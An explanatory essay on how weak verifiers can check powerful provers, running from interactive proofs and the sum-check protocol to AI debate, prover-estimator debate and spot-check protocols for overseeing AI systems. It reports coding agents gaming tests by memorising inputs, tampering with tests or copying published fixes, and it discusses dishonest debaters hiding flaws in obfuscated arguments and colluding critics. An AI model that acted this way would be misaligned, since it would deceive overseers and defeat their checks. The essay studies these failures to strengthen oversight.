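A million harmless inputs don't prove that a program is harmless on every input, as the rule hidden behind a serial number showed. If the inputs have a limited length and the program runs quickly, the claim is in coNP and may have no short proof. Some claims about every input do have short proofs, such as the claim that the hash program prints only even numbers. A verifier who can question a prover can check others. Wentworth had claims about every input in mind when he wrote that secure software is easier to write than to verify.

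A claim about a plan can be harder still, because it may alternate between the two forms. Suppose the system is negotiating with a supplier over ten rounds, and in each round it can make one of three offers and the supplier can give one of three replies. The system recommends an opening offer and says that it will get the company a good price whatever the supplier does. This means:

Whatever reply the company gets to each offer, it can choose its next offer so that it ends up with a good price.

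The obvious certificate is a table listing the right offer after every possible series of replies. For ten rounds, the table would have 1 + 3 + 9 + … + 3^9 = 29,524 entries, and for forty rounds, about six billion billion. With no limit on the number of rounds, such questions are typical of PSPACE. A commenter on Wentworth's post similarly classified whether a plan is free of hidden messages as roughly a coNP question, and whether some actions are the first half of a takeover strategy as closer to PSPACE.

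The managers can simplify the claim by asking in advance for the whole strategy, as a program that picks each offer. The claim is then that this program gets a good price for every series of replies, and one series of ten replies that leads to a bad price is enough to refute it.

The form of a claim also determines how much the managers have to trust whoever is looking for flaws. They can check a flaw that a critic reports without trusting the critic, but they do need some trust in a critic who reports none. Suppose a program has one serious flaw and ten critics each independently have an even chance of finding it. The chance that all ten miss it is 1/2^10, or about one in a thousand. If the critics are copies of one model with the same blind spots, that chance could be close to a half. If they share the harmful goal of the system that wrote the program, their failure to report a flaw may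 be no evidence that the program is safe.

In 2024, Wentworth returned to the dispute in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*. He argued that people often can't tell whether something they have paid for is any good. For example, someone may get a sore neck from a badly positioned chair or screen without realising why. In the comments, he added that if even one property of an AI system is both hard to verify and necessary for human survival, people can't safely leave the alignment of that system to AI. One of his examples was whether the system is strategically deceptive.

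A critic replied that Wentworth had changed the question from whether checking is easier than producing to whether checking is easy. This is a fair criticism of Wentworth's account of Christiano, but the managers need checking to be easy enough that they can do it. Verifying that a system only wants to write working software may well be easier than building such a system, but the managers may still be unable to do either.

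Some questions are also too vague to have any of these forms. Wentworth wrote that he couldn't state precisely what would make a refrigerator the best for him by his own long-term values. More computing power wouldn't help him choose one. Another commenter concluded that complexity classes don't apply to such a question because nobody has turned it into a mathematical problem.

### Coding agents in 2026

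Coding agents are AI systems that write, run and revise software with little supervision. Alibaba's Qwen Team argued in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) that, for these agents, producing complex candidate solutions has become easier than checking them reliably. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) similarly found that progress often depends more on verifying what agents do than on their raw ability.

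This doesn't contradict the usual view of NP, which compares checking a solution with finding a correct one. Producing a candidate solution that may be wrong has always been easy. But agents now produce long programs that look right and pass their tests, so it takes more work to find the wrong ones.

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) measured the difference between passing tests and meeting a specification. They gave agents 30 programming tasks, from a small text parser to an operating system kernel. Each specification required the program's features to work together, but the agents could see only tests of individual features, not the tests that combined them. For a database, a visible test might check that the program can join two tables, and a hidden test might check that it can join them and then group the results.

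Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests. On tasks where the reference solution took less than 10,000 lines of code, the largest gap between the pass rates on visible and hidden tests was 21 percentage points. Where it took more than 25,000 lines, the largest gap was 100 points, so at least one program passed every visible test and failed every hidden one. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs.

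Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as a measure of agents gaming the tests, but some of it may come from honest mistakes. More capable models had smaller gaps, so checking by tests doesn't simply get less reliable as agents improve. The hidden tests also worked well as a check, since each failure proved that the program had a flaw.

The Qwen Team found that agents sometimes passed tests by looking up the published fix or tampering with the tests. The final program doesn't always show this, so the team added a monitor that watched how the agents worked. The team also filtered out tasks with unclear instructions or unsuitable tests. Across three sets of software tasks, the rate of passing by cheating fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, while the rate of honest success rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. If both rates are shares of the same tasks, the total pass rate fell from about 69% to 61%, and someone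 looking only at test results would have concluded that the agents had got worse.

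## How a weak verifier can check a powerful prover

Suppose someone tells the managers that a program leaks no password on any input. Testing can't establish this, and the claim may have no short certificate. But in the 1980s, complexity theorists discovered that a verifier can check many claims of this kind by asking a more powerful prover random questions, even if the prover may be lying.

Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, named such an exchange an interactive proof. They presented an early version at a conference in 1985, and at the same conference Babai (1985), in *Trading Group Theory for Randomness*, independently introduced a similar idea. The verifier may toss coins and must finish in polynomial time, while the prover's computing power has no limit. In the usual definition, completeness and soundness become two numbers:

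- If the claim is true, some prover can get the verifier to accept with probability at least 2/3.
- If the claim is false, no prover can get the verifier to accept with probability above 1/3.

The exact numbers don't matter much, because the verifier can repeat the whole exchange and go with the majority. After 400 repetitions, the majority is wrong less than one time in a billion.

### Two networks with the names removed

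A graph is a set of points with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if renaming the points of one can turn it into the other. For example, a ring of six points is not isomorphic to a graph made of two separate triangles. Every point has two neighbours in both graphs, but only the ring has a path between every pair of points.

For larger graphs the question can be much harder, since there are about 9 × 10^157 ways to match up the points of two graphs with 100 points each. If the graphs are isomorphic, a correct matching is a certificate. If they aren't, nobody knew of a short certificate when Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, described an interactive proof:

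1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs.
2. The verifier renames the points of that graph at random and sends the result to the prover.
3. The prover answers which graph it came from.

If the graphs are not isomorphic, the renamed copy matches only one of them, and a powerful enough prover answers correctly every time. If they are isomorphic, the verifier is equally likely to produce any given copy from either graph. The copy then contains no information about the coin flip, so any prover, however intelligent, has a 50% chance of being right. Its chance of answering correctly thirty times in a row is less than one in a billion.

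This works like the cola test, but it tests a mathematical fact instead of someone's sense of taste. The verifier becomes convinced that the graphs are different without being able to tell them apart or learning how the prover does it.

### Why the verifier needs coins

The coin tosses are essential because, as Goldreich and colleagues point out, a verifier that never tosses coins can check only claims in NP, the ones with short certificates. The prover could work out every question such a verifier would ask and send all its answers at the start. Those answers would be a certificate, so the conversation would be unnecessary.

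So an interactive proof depends on the prover being unable to predict the verifier, but it never requires the verifier to predict the prover.

In Babai's version, the verifier is King Arthur and the prover is the magician Merlin. Arthur recognises Merlin's supernatural abilities but doesn't trust him. Arthur tosses his coins in public. The graph test would fail under this rule, because Merlin could see the coin and name the right graph every time. Babai and Moran (1988) nevertheless report a result by Goldwasser and Michael Sipser that any claim with an interactive proof also has one with public coins.

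For the graphs, Arthur can use the number of different renamed copies the two have between them. Leaving aside a correction for symmetrical graphs, this number is twice as large if the graphs aren't isomorphic as it is if they are. Arthur announces a random condition, and Merlin has to find a copy that meets it. Merlin succeeds more often when there are more copies to choose from, and seeing the coins doesn't add any copies.

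### The sum-check protocol

Both graph tests work because of a special feature of graphs. *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems* (Lund, Fortnow and colleagues, 1992) introduced a much more general method and used it to check the permanent, a quantity that counts, for example, the ways to pair up two groups of people who will accept only certain partners. Other researchers soon adapted the method to logical formulas. That version, called the sum-check protocol, is easy to follow on a small example.

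Suppose a program has three settings, x1, x2 and x3, each either on (1) or off (0). It leaks a password if x3 is off and at least one of x1 and x2 is on. The prover claims to know how many of the eight combinations leak.

The first step is to turn the rule into arithmetic. "Not x" becomes 1 − x, "x and y" becomes xy, and "x or y" becomes x + y − xy. The rule is then

g(x1, x2, x3) = (x1 + x2 − x1x2)(1 − x3)

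which equals 1 for a combination that leaks and 0 for one that doesn't. Adding up g over all eight combinations gives the number that leak, which is 3.

Unlike the original rule, g also has values for settings the program doesn't have, such as x1 = 5. The verifier will use these extra values to catch lies. To keep the numbers small, both parties work modulo 101, replacing every number with its remainder after division by 101. The count can't be more than 8, so different counts still have different remainders.

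An honest prover claims that the sum is 3, and the exchange goes as follows.

1. The prover leaves x1 open and adds up g over the four combinations of x2 and x3. The result is x1 + 1, and the prover sends this to the verifier. The verifier puts in 0 and 1, gets 1 and 2, and checks that they add up to 3. Then the verifier picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 5, and announces it. Since 5 + 1 = 6, the prover is now committed to the claim that the remaining sum is 6 when x1 is 5.
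2. With x1 fixed at 5, the prover adds up g over the two values of x3 and sends 5 − 4x2. The verifier checks that the values at 0 and 1, which are 5 and 1, add up to 6. The next random number is 10, and 5 − 40 is −35, or 66 modulo 101.
3. The prover sends 66 − 66x3. Its values at 0 and 1 are 66 and 0, which add up to 66 as they should. The last random number is 3, and 66 − 198 is −132, or 70 modulo 101.

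The verifier now puts all three random numbers into g:

g(5, 10, 3) = (5 + 10 − 50)(1 − 3) = (−35)(−2) = 70

The two results agree, so the verifier accepts that the count is 3. The verifier has computed g only once, at a point that isn't one of the eight combinations.

### A prover who says four

Suppose the prover falsely claims that four combinations leak. If it sends x1 + 1, the verifier will reject, because the values at 0 and 1 add up to 3. It might instead send 2x1 + 1, whose values are 1 and 3, which add up to 4.

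This line passes the first check, but it agrees with the true line, x1 + 1, only at 0. The verifier picks 0 with probability 1/101, and in that case the prover can tell the truth from then on without being caught. If the verifier picks any other number, the prover is committed to a new false claim. For example, if the verifier picks 5, the false line gives 11, but the remaining sum is 6.

The prover then needs a second false message whose values add up to 11, such as 5 + x2, which gives 5 and 6. It agrees with the true message, 5 − 4x2, only at 0. If the verifier picks 10, the false message gives 15 and the true one gives 66. For the third message, the prover can send 15 − 15x3, which agrees with the true one only at 1. If the verifier picks 3, this gives −30, or 71 modulo 101. But the verifier can compute g(5, 10, 3) itself, and it gets 70, so it rejects the claim.

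In *E-mail and the unexpected power of interaction*, Babai describes the principle using Merlin, the prover, who must cover each lie with another about something simpler until Arthur, the verifier, can check the last one himself.

Cleverer lies wouldn't help the prover much. Each true message is a straight line, because no variable in g is squared, and the verifier rejects any message that isn't one. Two different straight lines cross at most once modulo a prime such as 101. The prover can choose where its false line crosses the true one, but it has to send the line before it learns the random number. Its lie therefore has at most a 1/101 chance of going undetected in each round, and at most 3/101, or about 3%, over all three.

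A larger prime makes the error much smaller. With n variables, none raised to a power above d, and a prime p, the chance that the verifier accepts a false count is at most

nd / p

For a program with 100 settings, the count could be as high as 2^100, so p must be larger than that. If d is 10, the error is less than one in a billion billion billion. The verifier reads 100 short messages, whereas trying every combination would take about 10^30 runs.

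Engineers can turn any program that finishes within a set number of steps into a formula like this one, with extra variables to record the steps. If the prover then convinces the verifier that the count is 0, the verifier knows that no input leaks a password. So sum-check can establish a claim about every input even if the claim has no short certificate.

### From counting to games

This result surprised theorists, who, according to Lund and colleagues, had generally believed that interactive proofs could check little more than NP and couldn't handle the hardest claims in coNP. They were proved wrong within a month. According to the timeline in *Lecture Notes 22*, a university handout, Noam Nisan announced a protocol for the permanent that used several provers on 27 November 1989. On 13 December, he and three colleagues needed only one prover. On 26 December, Adi Shamir extended their method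 to everything in PSPACE.

Babai retells this as a fable. Merlin knows that 150 knights cannot sit at the Round Table without someone being next to an enemy. He has no short proof, and Arthur locks him in a cave rather than wait for him to go through every arrangement. Centuries later, Merlin receives the email of 13 December and writes to Arthur, offering to convince him with an error of at most 2^(−1000).

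Shamir's theorem is that IP = PSPACE, where IP is the class of questions whose yes answers have interactive proofs. *IP = PSPACE* (Shamir, 1992) describes the proofs that a verifier can check in polynomial time as "exactly those proofs that can be generated with polynomial space". An earlier conference paper, *IP=PSPACE (interactive proof=polynomial space)* (1990), also states that public coins are enough for these proofs and that the verifier always accepts an honest prover's true claim.

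In the arithmetic for a game, "for every reply" becomes multiplication, because a product of zeros and ones is 1 only if every factor is 1. "There is a move" becomes the rule for "or". Multiplying two polynomials adds their degrees (the degree is the highest power of the variable), so after forty such steps the degree could have doubled forty times, and a message might need a trillion numbers. Shamir kept the degree low by adding dummy variables.

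With this method, the managers could check the claim that some opening offer gets them a good price over forty rounds of negotiation, whatever the supplier does. They would exchange thousands of short messages with the prover instead of reading a table with six billion billion entries. Similarly, Anna, the club player, could check a claim that White can force a win within forty moves, even though she can't foresee what either side should play.

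The theorem also limits what a verifier can check this way. Someone with a small notebook and unlimited time could go through every possible conversation between the verifier and a prover, erasing as they went, and work out how often the best possible prover would convince the verifier. Any problem with an interactive proof is therefore in PSPACE, and this method can't verify answers to problems outside PSPACE, however able the prover is.

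### Soundness against any prover

The soundness condition covers every possible prover, including one that knows the protocol perfectly and has unlimited time to plan. Goldwasser and colleagues note that the verifier doesn't have to trust the prover or know its program, only trust that its own coin tosses are random.

In the sum-check example, the bound of 3/101 follows from a fact about straight lines and from the order in which the two parties send messages. The bound doesn't depend on how the prover thinks or what it wants, so a more intelligent prover can't do better than 3/101. It also can't persuade the verifier to accept a false claim, because the verifier only does arithmetic on the messages it receives.

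Interactive proofs are a second counterexample to the general claim that weak parties can't check strong ones. The dam agent had to read its successor's code, but the verifier in an interactive proof doesn't need to know anything about the prover. However, the verifier learns only that the stated claim is true, not what the prover will do next.

### Checking a computation without rerunning it

A regulator who doesn't have a company's weights may want to know whether the company's system really produced a given output. The early interactive proofs would be little help, because they can require an impractical amount of work from the prover. The prover may have to add up about 10^30 terms to write its first message about a program with 100 settings, which would take about 40,000 years at a billion billion terms per second.

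Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum (2017), in *Delegating Computation*, studied proofs in which an honest prover can be an ordinary computer. The prover runs in polynomial time and the verifier in nearly linear time, so doubling the input slightly more than doubles the verifier's work. Other researchers call such proofs doubly efficient.

The method treats a computation as layers of simple operations, each of which combines two numbers from the layer before. The prover first states the final result. A sum-check turns this into a claim about a random mixture of the numbers in the previous layer, another sum-check turns that into a claim about the layer before it, and so on back to the input. The last claim is about the input itself, so the verifier can check it without the prover's help. For 100 layers of a billion operations each, the verifier would need 100 sum-checks of roughly 60 rounds, or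 about 6,000 rounds in all, to check 100 billion operations.

How much work the verifier saves depends on the shape of the computation. The theorem, as Jin (2024) sets it out in lecture slides, applies to computations with a regular layout. The verifier's work hardly grows with the computation's size (the number of operations), but it does grow with its depth (the number of layers). The method therefore suits one pass through a neural network quite well, since the pass consists mostly of additions and multiplications in a moderate number of very wide layers. It is a poor fit for a process with a trillion steps in which each step needs the result of the one before.

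Succinct arguments can also handle long chains of steps. Chen and colleagues trace them to work by Joe Kilian and Silvio Micali, and report that versions known as SNARGs and SNARKs are widely used. In Kilian's approach, the prover runs the computation and encodes a record of it so that a single false step causes errors throughout the record. The prover then sends the verifier a hash of the record, a short number that serves as a fingerprint. The verifier picks random places in the record, and the prover reveals their contents, along with enough other hashes to show that the contents match the fingerprint.

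Suppose the code guarantees that a false record fails at least 10% of the possible spot checks. The chance that it passes 200 random checks is then at most 0.9^200, which is less than one in a billion. If the record has a trillion entries and each check looks at three of them, the verifier computes about 24,000 hashes, which takes a laptop a fraction of a second. Micali removed the back-and-forth between prover and verifier by using a hash of the fingerprint to choose the spot checks, so the prover can send everything in one message.

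Succinct arguments have a weaker form of soundness than interactive proofs. A prover that could find two different records with the same fingerprint could wait for the verifier's choices and then reveal whichever entries passed. Nobody knows how to find such a pair for a good hash function, but it isn't impossible, and Goldreich and colleagues stress the difference between an argument, where cheating is only infeasible, and a proof. A regulator who checks a succinct argument from a very capable AI system is assuming that the system hasn't found an attack on the hash function that people have missed. An interactive proof doesn't require that assumption.

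The company may also want to keep its weights secret. Goldreich and colleagues showed that, given secure encryption, a prover can establish any claim in NP while revealing only that it is true. Take the hosts who want to know whether they can seat their guests at three tables with no two enemies together. The prover shuffles the names of the tables, writes each guest's table on a card, and seals the cards in envelopes. The hosts pick a pair of enemies at random and open their envelopes. If the prover has a valid plan, they see two different tables chosen at random, so they learn nothing new. If it doesn't, opening the envelopes of at least one pair will reveal the problem. With 1,000 pairs of enemies, repeating this 20,000 times with a fresh shuffle each time reduces the chance of missing the problem to about two in a billion.

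### Checking an irreducible process

Succinct arguments work even if the computation is irreducible. Suppose someone with a laptop wants to know the colour of one cell in one of Wolfram's automata after a trillion steps, and there is no faster way to find out than to run them all. The owner of a much larger machine runs the steps and sends back the colour with a succinct argument. The person with the laptop can confirm the colour in seconds, although they couldn't have predicted it.

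A verifier can also check answers to the questions that the time hierarchy theorem shows to be hard, even without enough time to answer them itself, as long as someone else has done the computation and the hash function is secure.

So an agent's results may take little computation to check even if they take a lot to predict. The regulator could confirm that a particular set of weights, given a particular bug report, produced a particular change to the code. But somebody has to run the system before the regulator can check the result, so the check can prevent harm only if the company holds back the output until the regulator has finished.

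### What the verifier needs

All these guarantees depend on conditions that are easy to overlook, because the mathematics takes them for granted.

1. **A formally stated claim.** Both parties have to know exactly which calculation they are arguing about. "Three of the eight combinations leak" qualifies once someone has defined a leak. "This contract is a good one" doesn't, and Chen and colleagues give this as the main reason why the classical results don't carry over directly to work that people have to judge.

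2. **Reliable access to the input.** At the end of the sum-check, the verifier worked out g(5, 10, 3) without help. If the verifier had taken the formula from the prover, the prover could have supplied a different one, and the whole exchange would have been a valid proof about the wrong program. In the same way, the regulator needs a trustworthy fingerprint of the weights that the company actually uses.

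3. **Randomness that the prover can't foresee.** In the graph test with private coins, the coins have to stay secret throughout. In the sum-check, the prover may see each random number, but only after it has sent its message. If it knew in advance that the first number would be 5, it could claim a count of 4 and send 57x1 + 24. Modulo 101, the values at 0 and 1 add up to 4, and the value at 5 is 6, which is correct. The prover could then answer truthfully until the end, and the verifier would accept the false count.

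4. **An uncorrupted verifier.** The verifier's program has to carry out every check, and the prover must not be able to alter it. Suppose a programmer forgets the rule that each message must be a straight line. The prover can then send a polynomial of degree 100 that agrees with x1 + 1 everywhere except at 1, where it equals 3 instead of 2. The values at 0 and 1 add up to 4, and the lie succeeds unless the random number happens to be 1. One missing line of code has raised the prover's chance of success in the first round from 1/101 to 100/101.

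5. **A prover that can do the work and is willing to.** A more capable prover isn't necessarily capable enough. Deep Blue couldn't prove to Anna that White has a forced win within forty moves, because it looked at only a tiny part of the game. No known prover could show that the hash program never prints 0 for a 256-bit input, even if this is true. And a prover that could do the work may refuse, like the cola taster. The verifier then can't tell whether the claim is false, too hard to prove, or true and easy to prove for a prover that prefers not to.

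## Proof protocols that depend on human judgement

Suppose the managers' system drafts a contract with 10,000 clauses and claims that a careful lawyer would approve every one. Nobody has a formula for what a lawyer would approve, so the managers have to consult one. They can't pay for 10,000 consultations, so they want an interactive proof that needs only a few.

Complexity theorists would treat the lawyer as an oracle, a black box that answers questions. The prover and the verifier can both learn what the lawyer thinks of a clause, but neither can inspect or use how the lawyer's mind produces that opinion.

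### Questions a lawyer can't answer

At the end of the sum-check example, the verifier evaluated a formula at x1 = 5, although the program's settings could only be 0 or 1. Now suppose a contract has two optional clauses, and x1 and x2 are each 1 if the corresponding clause is included and 0 if not. h(x1, x2) is 1 if the lawyer would approve that version of the contract and 0 if not. The lawyer can judge all four versions, but there is no contract with x1 = 5 and x2 = 10.

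The verifier could calculate a value from the four real verdicts. The simplest polynomial that agrees with them gives

h(5, 10) = 36 h(0, 0) − 45 h(1, 0) − 40 h(0, 1) + 50 h(1, 1)

This requires every verdict, and with 100 optional clauses there would be 2^100 of them. Asking the lawyer to make up a number wouldn't help, because the number would almost certainly not fit the polynomial.

A cleverer protocol may not avoid the problem. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that IP = PSPACE is false for computations that consult a black box, as complexity theorists showed in 1994.

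Suppose the lawyer would reject only one of the contract's 10,000 clauses, and the verifier can ask the lawyer about only 100. A dishonest prover can say the same things an honest prover would say if every clause were acceptable. The verifier can therefore detect the problem only by asking the lawyer about the bad clause, and the prover's statements won't help locate it. If the bad clause is equally likely to be anywhere in the contract, the verifier has a 1% chance of finding it.

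A theorem relativises if it stays true when all parties have access to the same oracle, which IP = PSPACE does not. In 2025, AISI's alignment team proposed a rule of thumb, quoted by Chen and colleagues, that a result about interactive proofs must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. The rule is meant for claims that people have to judge, so the managers can still use sum-check to show that a program leaks no password, because they have the program's code. A result that relativises may also be useless for other reasons, such as assuming provers with unlimited computing power.

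### Two provers on opposite sides

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed adding a second prover. In their protocol, called debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides who won. In the contract example, the second prover names a clause it thinks the lawyer would reject, and the lawyer reads that clause. One consultation is enough if the second prover can find a bad clause whenever there is one.

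Debates can also narrow a question down over several turns. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a program. The critic claims that one function returns a wrong value. The programmer who wrote the change traces through the function, the critic disputes a single call to a software library, and the programmer cites the library's documentation. The critic replies that the company runs a different version of the library, so the judge has to check only the version number.

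Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that DEBATE = PSPACE, where DEBATE is the class of questions that a polynomial-time judge can settle by watching two provers with unlimited computing power. The proof is much simpler than Shamir's. For example, the provers might debate whether the company can get a good deal from a supplier over forty rounds, whatever the supplier does. One prover chooses the company's offers and the other chooses the supplier's replies. If each has three options per round, there are 9^40 (about 10^38) possible negotiations, but the provers play out only one, and a person judges whether it ended in a good deal. If the claim is true, the first prover can always reach a good deal, and if it is false, the second can always prevent one.

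This theorem relativises because the person has to judge only one deal that could really happen, and never an impossible one, such as a deal with x1 = 5.

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues added cross-examination to debate. Suppose a debater calls a clause "standard" and later picks whichever meaning of the word is convenient. Its opponent can ask a copy of the debater, saved when it made the statement, what the word meant. The copy doesn't know how the debate continued, so a liar has trouble keeping its answers consistent.

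Cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of questions whose yes answers have certificates that may be exponentially long. Nobody could read a certificate that long, but the copies of a debater have to answer as if they were all looking at the same one.

In each case, a claim that depends on human judgement requires provers who compete:

| Class of questions | If the claim is fully formal | If the claim depends on an oracle |
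|---|---|---|
| PSPACE | One prover | Two competing provers |
| NEXP | Two provers who can't talk to each other | Two competing provers, with cross-examination |
| RE (yes answers that some program can eventually confirm, such as "this program halts") | Two provers who share entangled quantum particles but can't talk | Two competing provers who can point to entries in a table of unlimited size |

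Debate requires the two models to actually compete. Chen and colleagues object that it assumes two equally able models, at least one of which tells the truth. A critic that shares the first prover's harmful goal could leave a bad clause unchallenged, so the soundness of a debate depends on the opponent's goals, unlike that of an ordinary interactive proof.

### Checking one step of a long task

An honest debater with limited computing power might also lose because it can't work out the right move. In the negotiation, it might have to search a large part of the 10^38 possibilities. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras therefore designed doubly efficient debate, in which the honest side does only slightly more work than the task takes and wins even if its opponent has unlimited computing power.

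Suppose a system has completed a task in a trillion steps, some of which required a human judgement. In one version of the protocol, the first prover states what was in the computer's memory halfway through. The second prover says which half contains a mistake, and they repeat this on that half. After 40 halvings, the verifier checks the single step that is left, asking a person if it involves a judgement. The protocol is simpler with cross-examination. The first prover writes out the whole record, the second points to a mistake, and the verifier checks only that part.

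People don't always agree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also have a version of their protocol for uncertain judgements. In their example, a model reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. It excludes a study as flawed and has to state the probability that a person would agree, say 75%. If the opponent objects, the verifier asks a sample of people. The first model wins if close to 75% of them call the study flawed.

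The number of people depends on a quantity K, which measures how much small errors can add up. If every judgement's probability shifts by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final answer must shift by less than K points. The verifier asks for

192 × d² × log 100

answers, where d is 150K, rounded up. Even if K is 1, that is about 20 million answers to one question, because the verifier has to detect errors of less than a fifth of a percentage point. A tighter proof might need far fewer, and a version that the researchers checked in Lean uses different constants. The theorem promises a number that doesn't grow with the length of the task, which is not the same as a small number.

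People answer these questions only during training. Afterwards, users trust the first model's output unless the second model objects, so the managers would be treating the absence of an objection as approval.

The theorems also cover only tasks that a person could in principle check by reading a complete record of reasonable length. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what to do when a powerful system reaches its answer by a computation with no such record.

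### Flaws that neither debater can find

Irving hired Beth Barnes at OpenAI to test debate on people. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that in the experiments, two people argued about the answer to a physics problem, one of them for a wrong answer, and a third person who didn't know the answer judged the debate.

The dishonest debaters found several ways to win, and the researchers kept changing the rules to stop them. When debaters avoided awkward questions, the researchers made both sides state explicit claims and objections, and they added cross-examination to deal with ambiguous wording. Probabilities caused a subtler problem. Suppose an event has a 98% chance of happening. If the judge favours whoever gave the outcome a higher probability, a debater who says 99.99% beats one who says 98% in 98 debates out of 100. The researchers switched to a scoring rule that penalises the overconfident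 debater so heavily in the other two debates that the honest debater scores better on average.

Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither debater could locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem and could not fix it.

A simplified example uses a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them. The dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, divides the possible factors into ten ranges, and asserts of each range that it contains no factor. The honest debater knows that at least one of these assertions is false but can't say which. If the honest debater chooses a range to examine more closely, the dishonest debater divides it into ten smaller ones.

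Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would fool a judge, because the judge could learn that factors are hard to find. But they could construct arguments of the same kind for every physics problem they had been studying, and those looked like honest arguments. In their method, the debater chooses a supporting claim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong, then defends that claim in the same way, and so on. In the end, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

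The judge can't simply reject long arguments, because honest ones can be long too. One honest argument had around 30 steps with less than half of it written out. In some steps, the two sides disagreed only over whether a claim was nearly certain or 96% likely. Suppose an argument needs 30 independent steps to be right, and the judge gives each one a probability of 96%. The whole argument then has a probability of

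0.96^30 ≈ 0.29

so an honest debater would lose unless the judge could reliably tell 96% from nearly 100%.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust a debate between realistic systems only if the debaters have enough computing power to check the argument in full. Debaters limited to polynomial time can establish only claims in MA, which is like NP except that the verifier may toss coins. That is far less than PSPACE. Long experience may justify an expert's 90% confidence in a claim even if the expert has no step-by-step argument that a layperson could check. Training may justify a network's confidence in the same way.

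### Betting on the weak step

The honest debater in the prime example knows that one of the ten claims is false. Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues proposed in 2025, gives that debater credit for knowing this.

The prover breaks its argument into smaller claims. The estimator gives each claim a probability of being true, without having to find the false one. The prover then chooses a claim, says whether its probability is too high or too low, and scores points if it is right. The two repeat the process on that claim until a person can judge what is left.

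Suppose that exactly one of ten claims is false and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a probability of 90%. The prover picks one and says that 90% is too low. If a person could judge the claim immediately, the prover would gain 0.1 points when it is true and lose 0.9 points when it is false, so on average it would gain

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

A prover that doesn't know where its own argument fails can't profit from hiding the flaw.

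But the estimator can also cast doubt on good arguments by giving low probabilities to many of their steps. The honest prover is sure to win only if its argument is stable, meaning small errors in the steps have only a limited effect on the conclusion. Formally, an argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε whenever each step is wrong with probability at most ε, however the errors are correlated.

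In the researchers' example, two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. Critics would have to overturn a quarter of those favourable studies to remove the majority, so the argument is 4-stable. If each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of losing the majority is at most 4%. An argument with 100 steps that all have to be right is 100-stable, which is weaker. Even if each step has only a 1% chance of error, the conclusion could be wrong every time, because exactly one step might fail each time.

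Stability matters for completeness but not for soundness. If the only available argument for a true claim is unstable, the protocol rejects the claim. Rejecting a true claim is safer for the managers than accepting a false one, but the protocol could exclude a lot of careful reasoning in which every step matters.

The guarantee can also be expensive. For an argument with d levels, the honest prover's expected score is at least

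1 / ρ^(d+1)

With ρ = 4 and five levels, this is 1/4,096, a weak training signal. The estimator needs more computing power than the prover, and the upper bound on how much more includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims at each step. For ten claims, that factor alone is about a billion, so the researchers assume that q is small and fixed. They also corrected an error in the main theorem of an earlier version, which had defined stability differently.

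AISI funds research on these problems, and its research agenda *Computational Complexity Theory* describes all current debate protocols as insufficient in at least some way. One open problem is systematic human error. If lawyers consistently overlook a certain loophole, an honest debater may have no way to win by pointing it out. AISI also worries that an AI system could present many pieces of evidence that look independent but come from the same source.

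### One prover and a spot check

Chen and colleagues wanted to avoid relying on an honest opponent, so they looked for protocols that relativise with only one prover.

They start from a proof that this is impossible in general. In *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) studied computations that consult a random oracle, which gives an unrelated random answer to each new question. They proved that some computations with t steps can't be checked with substantially fewer than t questions to the oracle. Interaction with the prover doesn't help, nor does assuming that the prover has limited computing power.

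But a lawyer's answers aren't random, and a task may not depend on every answer. Chen and colleagues found two ways to avoid the impossibility result.

The first works for robust computations. A computation is ε-robust if its result stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. Their cheapest protocol for this case has three main steps:

1. The prover lists every question that the task put to the oracle, with the answers, and sends the verifier a hash of the list.
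2. The prover gives a succinct argument that these answers lead to the claimed result.
3. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random, has the prover reveal them, and puts the same questions to a person.

Suppose a task is 1%-robust, so the verifier asks 200 questions. If more than 1% of the listed answers are false, the chance that all 200 are correct is at most

0.99^200 ≈ 0.13

If no more than 1% of the judgements are false, robustness guarantees that the result is still right. The theorem guarantees only that the verifier accepts a false claim at most half the time, but the verifier can ask more questions. If more than 1% of the judgements are false, about 2,060 questions would reduce the chance of missing all the false ones to one in a billion. These numbers would be the same for ten thousand judgements or ten billion.

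This protocol assumes that the prover can't break the hash function. Chen and colleagues also give protocols that are sound against a prover with unlimited computing power. If no question depends on an earlier answer, the number of questions is proportional to 1/ε for a fixed chance of error, which for a 1%-robust task is again on the order of 100, up to a constant factor. If the questions come in several dependent rounds, the number also grows in proportion to the number of rounds, up to logarithmic factors.

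Chen and colleagues introduce their work with a contract in which every passage has to be correct, but a claim of that kind isn't robust to small changes in the human judgements. If a lawyer would reject one clause in 10,000, changing that one answer, or 0.01% of the total, changes the assessment of the contract from bad to good. A claim that most studies support a drug is much more robust. If two thirds of them do, changing the judgements on 1% of the studies doesn't affect the conclusion.

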